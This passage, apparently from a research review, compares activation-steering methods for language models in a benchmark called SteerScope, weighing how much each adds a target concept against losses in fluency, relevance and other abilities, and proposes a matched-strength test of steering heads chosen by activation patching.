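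SteerScope contains a similar comparison, between A-PSR, which intervenes at all layers, and S-PSR, a version that intervenes only at layer 20. In English on the 2B model, S-PSR added less of the concept than A-PSR (0.78 against 1.31), but reduced relevance more (by 0.59 against 0.48) and fluency much more (by 0.38 against 0.07). S-PSR also did worse on all three measures in the 9B model, though the gaps in concept and fluency were much smaller. A single site may need a larger push to achieve the same effect, and the damage grows faster than the size of the push. But Yang and colleagues chose layer 20 to match earlier work, without using mediation scores, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a well-chosen site would perform.

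AUSteer, which changes a few selected numbers, had small side effects in SteerScope, but it also had almost no effect on the target, with concept expression changing by about −0.01 in both models. The small side effects are therefore not evidence that it is selective. Neither AUSteer nor CAS-BiPO measures mediation when choosing which numbers to change, so their results can't show whether using mediation scores to choose them reduces side effects.

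SteerScope can't test the benefit of choosing components by activation patching because none of its 23 methods does so. Raj's study and the two by Li and co-authors can't either, because they steer the whole residual stream at a chosen layer. GCM compares heads chosen by patching with random heads and with all heads, but it measures general ability only with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and Raj's results on GSM8K show how much such an exam can miss.

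A fair test would compare steering the heads chosen by patching, an equal number of random heads, and all heads. It would adjust the steering strength separately for each set until all three produced the same amount of verse on held-out prompts, then measure the losses in fluency, written mathematics and safety. Without that adjustment, a method can appear to have fewer side effects just because it steers less.
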